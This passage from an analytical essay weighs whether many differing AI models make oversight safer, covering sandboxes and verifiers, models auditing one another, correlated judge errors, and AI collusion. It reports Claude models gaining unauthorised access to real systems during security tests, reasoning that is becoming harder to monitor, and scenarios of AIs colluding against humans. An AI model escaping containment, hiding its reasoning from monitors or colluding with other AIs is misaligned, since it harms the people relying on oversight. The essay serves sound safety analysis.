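Testers have often relied on the model's written reasoning to notice such things, but that reasoning is becoming less reliable for this purpose. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic is therefore developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Monitors built for one network may need further development before they can interpret another, particularly one with a different architecture, so every unusual model added to a team could require this extra work.

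### Bold search, cautious acceptance

Advocates of many differing models can reply that a laboratory doesn't have to trust a model to use its ideas. The laboratory can run unusual models in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which they can't reach outside systems. It can let them propose anything there, because it accepts only the results that pass a strict verifier. It then puts those results to use in stages, starting where a mistake would do little harm.

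The plan works very well where the checks are good. The ecologist's test accepted 1 per cent of wrong explanations, so about 100 wrong ones remained from 10,000 candidates. A second test that is equally accurate and fails for unrelated reasons would leave about one wrong explanation alongside the right one. She could also guard against a biased judge by testing a random tenth of the proposals it rejects. If many of those succeeded, she would know the judge was discarding good ideas.

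Sandboxes can fail to contain models, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking part in security tests, without their usual safeguards against hacking, and reached the internet because another organisation had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic blames poor operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A verifier that checked only the models' final answers would have missed the harm, because it happened while the models were searching for those answers.

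Some searches cannot be done entirely on a computer. Somebody eventually has to make a proposed microbe to find out whether it is useful or dangerous, so the laboratory's precautions have to work before anyone knows how dangerous it is.

Releasing a result or a model in stages catches common problems better than rare ones. If a failure happens once in 10,000 uses, a first stage of 1,000 uses has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. Harm that takes years to appear can go undetected in every stage.

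Strict verifiers can also narrow the search, because they reward what is easy to measure. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* calls the general problem the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what they easily can and treat everything else as unimportant. For example, a battery electrolyte must conduct ions, remain stable against the electrodes and be practical to manufacture. If only conductivity has a quick, strict test, a team of very different models could keep finding better conductors that are too unstable to use or too hard to make.

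## Whether differing models restrain one another or add danger

A developer can test a model before use and also have other models monitor it while it works. Some advocates of diversity think many differing models would restrain one another, as rival institutions do. Their critics expect that more models would create more ways for things to go wrong, or that powerful models would make agreements that exclude people.

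### Checks and balances

In the TEDx talk, Evans compared a powerful AI to a king. Some AIs would audit and discipline others, as parliament limits the king and courts limit parliament. Evans wanted these AIs to have perspectives and values that might be far from human ones, because training them to want exactly what people want would restrict them to what people already do.

Evans and colleagues later used the same idea to criticise preference training, which they compare to a parent correcting a child. They don't think such correction can work for billions of agents, and would rely on institutions like a courtroom, with humans in some of the roles. They warn that without AI auditors, a financial regulator would be using business graduates with spreadsheets to catch trading platforms that use AI to collude.

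The technology writer Ramez Naam contrasts a "Singleton" world, in which the most trustworthy people build one extremely powerful AI before anyone else, with a "Plural" world, in which almost everyone has access to capable models. Naam argues that the burden of proof falls on those who want a single system, because concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the twentieth century, while the fear of a runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 essay by an AI safety researcher, argues that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, including a well-behaved AI.

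The historical analogy leaves out that Parliament could restrain the king because it could refuse him taxes. An auditing AI would need some comparable power over the AI it audits, or over the people who run it.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) tried to test the idea in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*. They argue from theorems by Gödel and Turing that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a sufficiently general AI, and propose a population of AIs with partly different goals, none of which dominates. They ran ten debates on ethical subjects such as euthanasia, in two versions. In one, commercial models debated with a human expert who made provocative arguments. In the other, open models debated with one another, and two of them had instructions to be subversive.

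Across 1,029 comments, the commercial models seldom changed their opinions, and their comments formed at most about five clusters of meaning. The open models often changed their opinions, and their comments formed more than twelve clusters. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes the open models as the more resilient ecosystem.

The experiment gives little support to that description, because it measured changes in what models wrote and not whether one model stopped another from doing harm. According to a preprint of the study, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), two open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, agreed strongly with the subversive agents, thereby spreading extreme views instead of restraining them. Tone and complexity also make up 60 per cent of the score for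 stability of opinion, so a model that kept its view but expressed it more angrily and at greater length could appear to have changed its mind. A human provoked one group and two models provoked the other, so comparing the groups can't isolate the effect of openness or diversity.

The mathematical premise is also weaker than it sounds. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no program can decide, for every possible AI, whether it will always behave as intended. But a developer needs a guarantee only for the AI it builds. They give the example of a system that passes every output through a judge and substitutes a safe output whenever the judge rejects one. The hard part is writing a judge that captures human values. The undecidability theorem also gives no reason to prefer many AIs, since a group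 of programs running together is itself a program.

### Agreements that leave people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that having many AIs would not make humanity safer. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, on the book's website, argues that a thousand AIs would not help if they all cared about slightly different strange things. If developers could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might bargain for a tenth of the universe on humanity's behalf, but Yudkowsky and Soares think current training methods come nowhere near that success rate.

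The conclusion that a large group of AIs would include a good one depends heavily on each AI's chance of being good. If each independently had a one-in-ten chance, a group of fifty would almost certainly include a good one. If each had a one-in-a-million chance, the group's chance would be only about one in 20,000. The chances would also not be independent, because a mistake in a training method that every developer uses would affect all of the AIs.

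AIs that balance one another might still not protect people. The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* aims to recreate constitutional checks and balances among AIs. Bayesian Investor's reply, *cooperation with and between agis* (2022), suggests that the AIs might deal fairly with one another while acting as an unchecked government over humans. European powers in the nineteenth century balanced one another and still divided up Africa. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, also from the book's website, adds that several AIs might jointly build one successor to pursue a combination of their goals.

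The engineer Eric Drexler is more hopeful. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, published in AI Prospects, argues that collusion generally gets harder as the parties' knowledge, situations and roles become more diverse and adversarial. Drexler has in mind systems that answer questions, not agents free to pursue their own projects. *Just to restate the standard argument against*, a reply in the online debate about this proposal, concedes that developers might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about AIs far more capable than people, and neither has experiments on such systems.

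### Five models

Suppose five models each have a 10 per cent chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is

$$1-0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

and the chance that all five fail is $0.1^5$, or 0.00001. If their failures are perfectly correlated, either all five fail or none does, so both chances are 0.1. The average number of failures is 0.5 in either case. Diversity only spreads them out, which helps where one sound model is enough to prevent harm and hurts where one bad model is enough to cause it.

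Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. A simple way to represent this is to assume that the five models share one fate with probability $r$ and otherwise fail independently, which gives every pair an error correlation of $r$:

| Error correlation | At least one fails | At least three fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 32% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
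| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A correlation of 0.3 makes it about 3,000 times more likely that all five models fail, but reduces the chance of at least one failure only from 41 to 32 per cent. Somewhat similar models can therefore lose most of the protection that diversity offers and keep most of the danger. The figures in the table would differ under other patterns of correlation. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues claim in a preprint that the chance of every agent turning harmful falls exponentially as the number of agents grows. This assumes that the agents are independent. With a correlation of 0.3 in this simple model, that chance would never fall below 3 per cent, however many agents there were.

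One sound model can be enough to catch an error in a piece of work. If five models audit a safety report and a person investigates every objection, an error gets through only if all five miss it. But using more auditors also increases false alarms. If each model independently objects to 10 per cent of sound reports, 41 per cent of sound reports will cause a false alarm.

With misuse, by contrast, more models add danger, because someone who wants help with a weapon can ask every available model and needs only one to comply. If fifty models each had an independent 10 per cent chance of having inadequate safeguards, the chance that at least one did would be 99.5 per cent. A reader commenting on Naam's essay makes this objection by imagining a world with a "wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

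Naam could answer that the sound models would help the defenders, who greatly outnumber the attackers. This is a good answer for harms that people can notice and reverse, such as most fraud, but it is less convincing for an engineered disease. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) draws a similar distinction in finance, where defensive AI that detects and responds to trouble can contain ordinary losses, but only AI used for prevention can stop the irreversible failure of a whole system.

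Some harms happen only when many models fail together. If one bank's model sells in a panic, other banks can buy, but if every bank's model sells at once, there may be no buyers. Differing models clearly help here. The same paper points out that AI monitors built on one underlying model share its blind spots, and adding more copies does not remove them.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent's error can spread through a chain when the next agent accepts it as valid input. If the next agent uses a different model, it might catch an error that the previous agent missed, but it could also add one that the previous agent would not have made.

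Naam mainly fears concentrated power, which depends more on who controls the models than on how the models differ. One company could own several very different models and face no restraint from outside. Rival companies could still compete while running the same open model, although their systems would share its flaws.

### Whether models catch each other's mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what happens when AI models judge or train other models. They first needed a measure of similarity that does not rise merely because two models are both accurate. Two models that each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 82 per cent of them even if their errors are independent: 81 per cent where both are right and 1 per cent where both are wrong. The measure is therefore

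$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

If the two models agree on 91 per cent of questions, they score (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without showing them the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because better models tend to resemble good judges, but Goel and colleagues still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the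 multiple-choice version, by 51 per cent to 41. Using a different model as the judge is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on the answers of smaller models that had specialised in a task, in 12 pairings across 15 tasks. The larger model improved more when the two models had initially made different mistakes, even after controlling for the gap in their accuracy.

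More worryingly, when Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, they found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This agrees with the study of correlated errors by Kim, Garg and colleagues, and suggests that AI checkers may become less independent just as people rely on them more. Both studies used multiple-choice questions. Goel and colleagues also note that they showed a correlation between similarity and poor oversight, not that one causes the other.

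Later work mostly confirms that differing models share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated that nine judges from seven families of models carried only about as much information as two independent judges. In the formula for averaging errors, that corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.4. The panel's majority votes were 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that both made errors on the same cases. Human raters disagreed about some of those cases, so some of the shared errors may not be the judges' fault.

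Picking a checker from another company may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out the chance that two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

A modest improvement in the accuracy of two checkers can reduce the false claims they both accept by more than a modest gain in their independence. Suppose each checker accepts 20 per cent of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36. Both will then accept the same false claim 9.8 per cent of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2 per cent, while keeping the original correlation and reducing each checker's error rate to 15 per cent lowers it to 6.8 per cent.

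Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models. They used simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity for signs that a claim was true, rather than relying only on the models' answers. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind, that rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. It ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs. A developer would therefore do better to test particular pairs on claims with known answers than to assume that different companies' models fail differently.

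They also propose a check that needs no known answers. The ecologist could ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. Both claims can't be true, so if both models accept both, they must share an error. The check gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because two models can also give answers that are consistent but wrong.

A mixed team can be useful even when its members' failures are correlated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which people who wrote the same program separately made many of the same mistakes. In the new experiment, AI agents using different models and programming languages wrote 48 versions. On a million test cases, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Many of the shared faults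 came from hard or ambiguous parts of the instructions that all the agents received.

Even so, letting three versions vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a trio, and 68 per cent of the possible trios had no failures. A developer who could identify the best single version might not need the vote, but identifying it in advance is often hard.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when similar models make the same mistake, their agreement looks like corroboration. It recommends treating unanimous agreement about an unfamiliar situation as a possible warning sign, and adding checks of a different kind, such as human review or fixed rules. For the ecologist, putting out new traps may be a better check on one model's explanation than asking four more models to read it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises a similar concern about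 software: if similar models write, defend and test a program, all three will overlook the same flaws.

### Different ideas, shared conduct

If the ecologist can test all five hypotheses about the missing insects, it may be enough for one of them to be right. But a single model that invents trap records could ruin her study. She would therefore want models with very different ideas and the same high standards of honesty. Evans, like Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, wants broader diversity and welcomes differences in values too.

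Models can oppose one another without having different standards. Two lawyers argue opposite sides of a case under the same rules of evidence, and two instances can attack and defend a theory without either inventing data. But if the shared standards contain a mistake, every model will have it, and a model auditing another's conduct will probably overlook it. The ecologist might still want some human auditors, or models with different training that can raise objections but can't act.

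It is less certain that developers can train how models behave without narrowing their ideas. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites Yang and Holtzman, who measured how many plausible next steps a model has as it writes. Post-training reduced the number from about 12 to about 1.2. Over ten steps, that cuts the possible continuations from about 60 billion to about six. Many of the lost continuations would have been rewordings or nonsense, so this doesn't measure the loss of ideas. But *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) reports that post-trained models also have less conceptual diversity, and that researchers have done too little work on making AI safe without making it uniform. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes a direct conflict between safety, which calls for similar outputs, and creative work, where different outputs are valued.

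Mathematically, preference training can avoid this conflict. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers contain invented data. If raters take one point off those answers and score all honest answers equally, training at the strength used in the earlier example ($\beta = 0.2$) reduces the share with invented data to less than 0.1 per cent. Among the honest answers, pesticides and a changed migration route keep the same relative probabilities as before.

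In practice, training does not neatly separate a model's ideas from its conduct. Raters usually judge an answer as a whole and may prefer a familiar explanation. The same weights produce both ideas and conduct, so changing one can affect the other.

Some evidence suggests that the loss is smaller than it looks, or that developers can avoid part of it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a study by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-trained models kept more diversity among their high-quality outputs. A model without this training may produce more variety overall, but much of it is of little use. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) proposes combining the versions of a model from before and after post-training as they generate text, to give users more control over the balance between variety and quality. Since the earlier version has not learned the same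 standards of conduct, the combination would also need safety testing.

Developers might also teach conduct earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) improved models' conduct by adding synthetic text to their pretraining data, with only a marginal effect on general abilities. Kutasov and colleagues improved conduct with a small amount of training on ethical advice. Neither result shows whether the models kept their range of ideas, because a model can score just as well on tests of ability while giving the same few hypotheses. A direct experiment would have experts count the distinct, worthwhile hypotheses that several different models produce before and after training on conduct alone.
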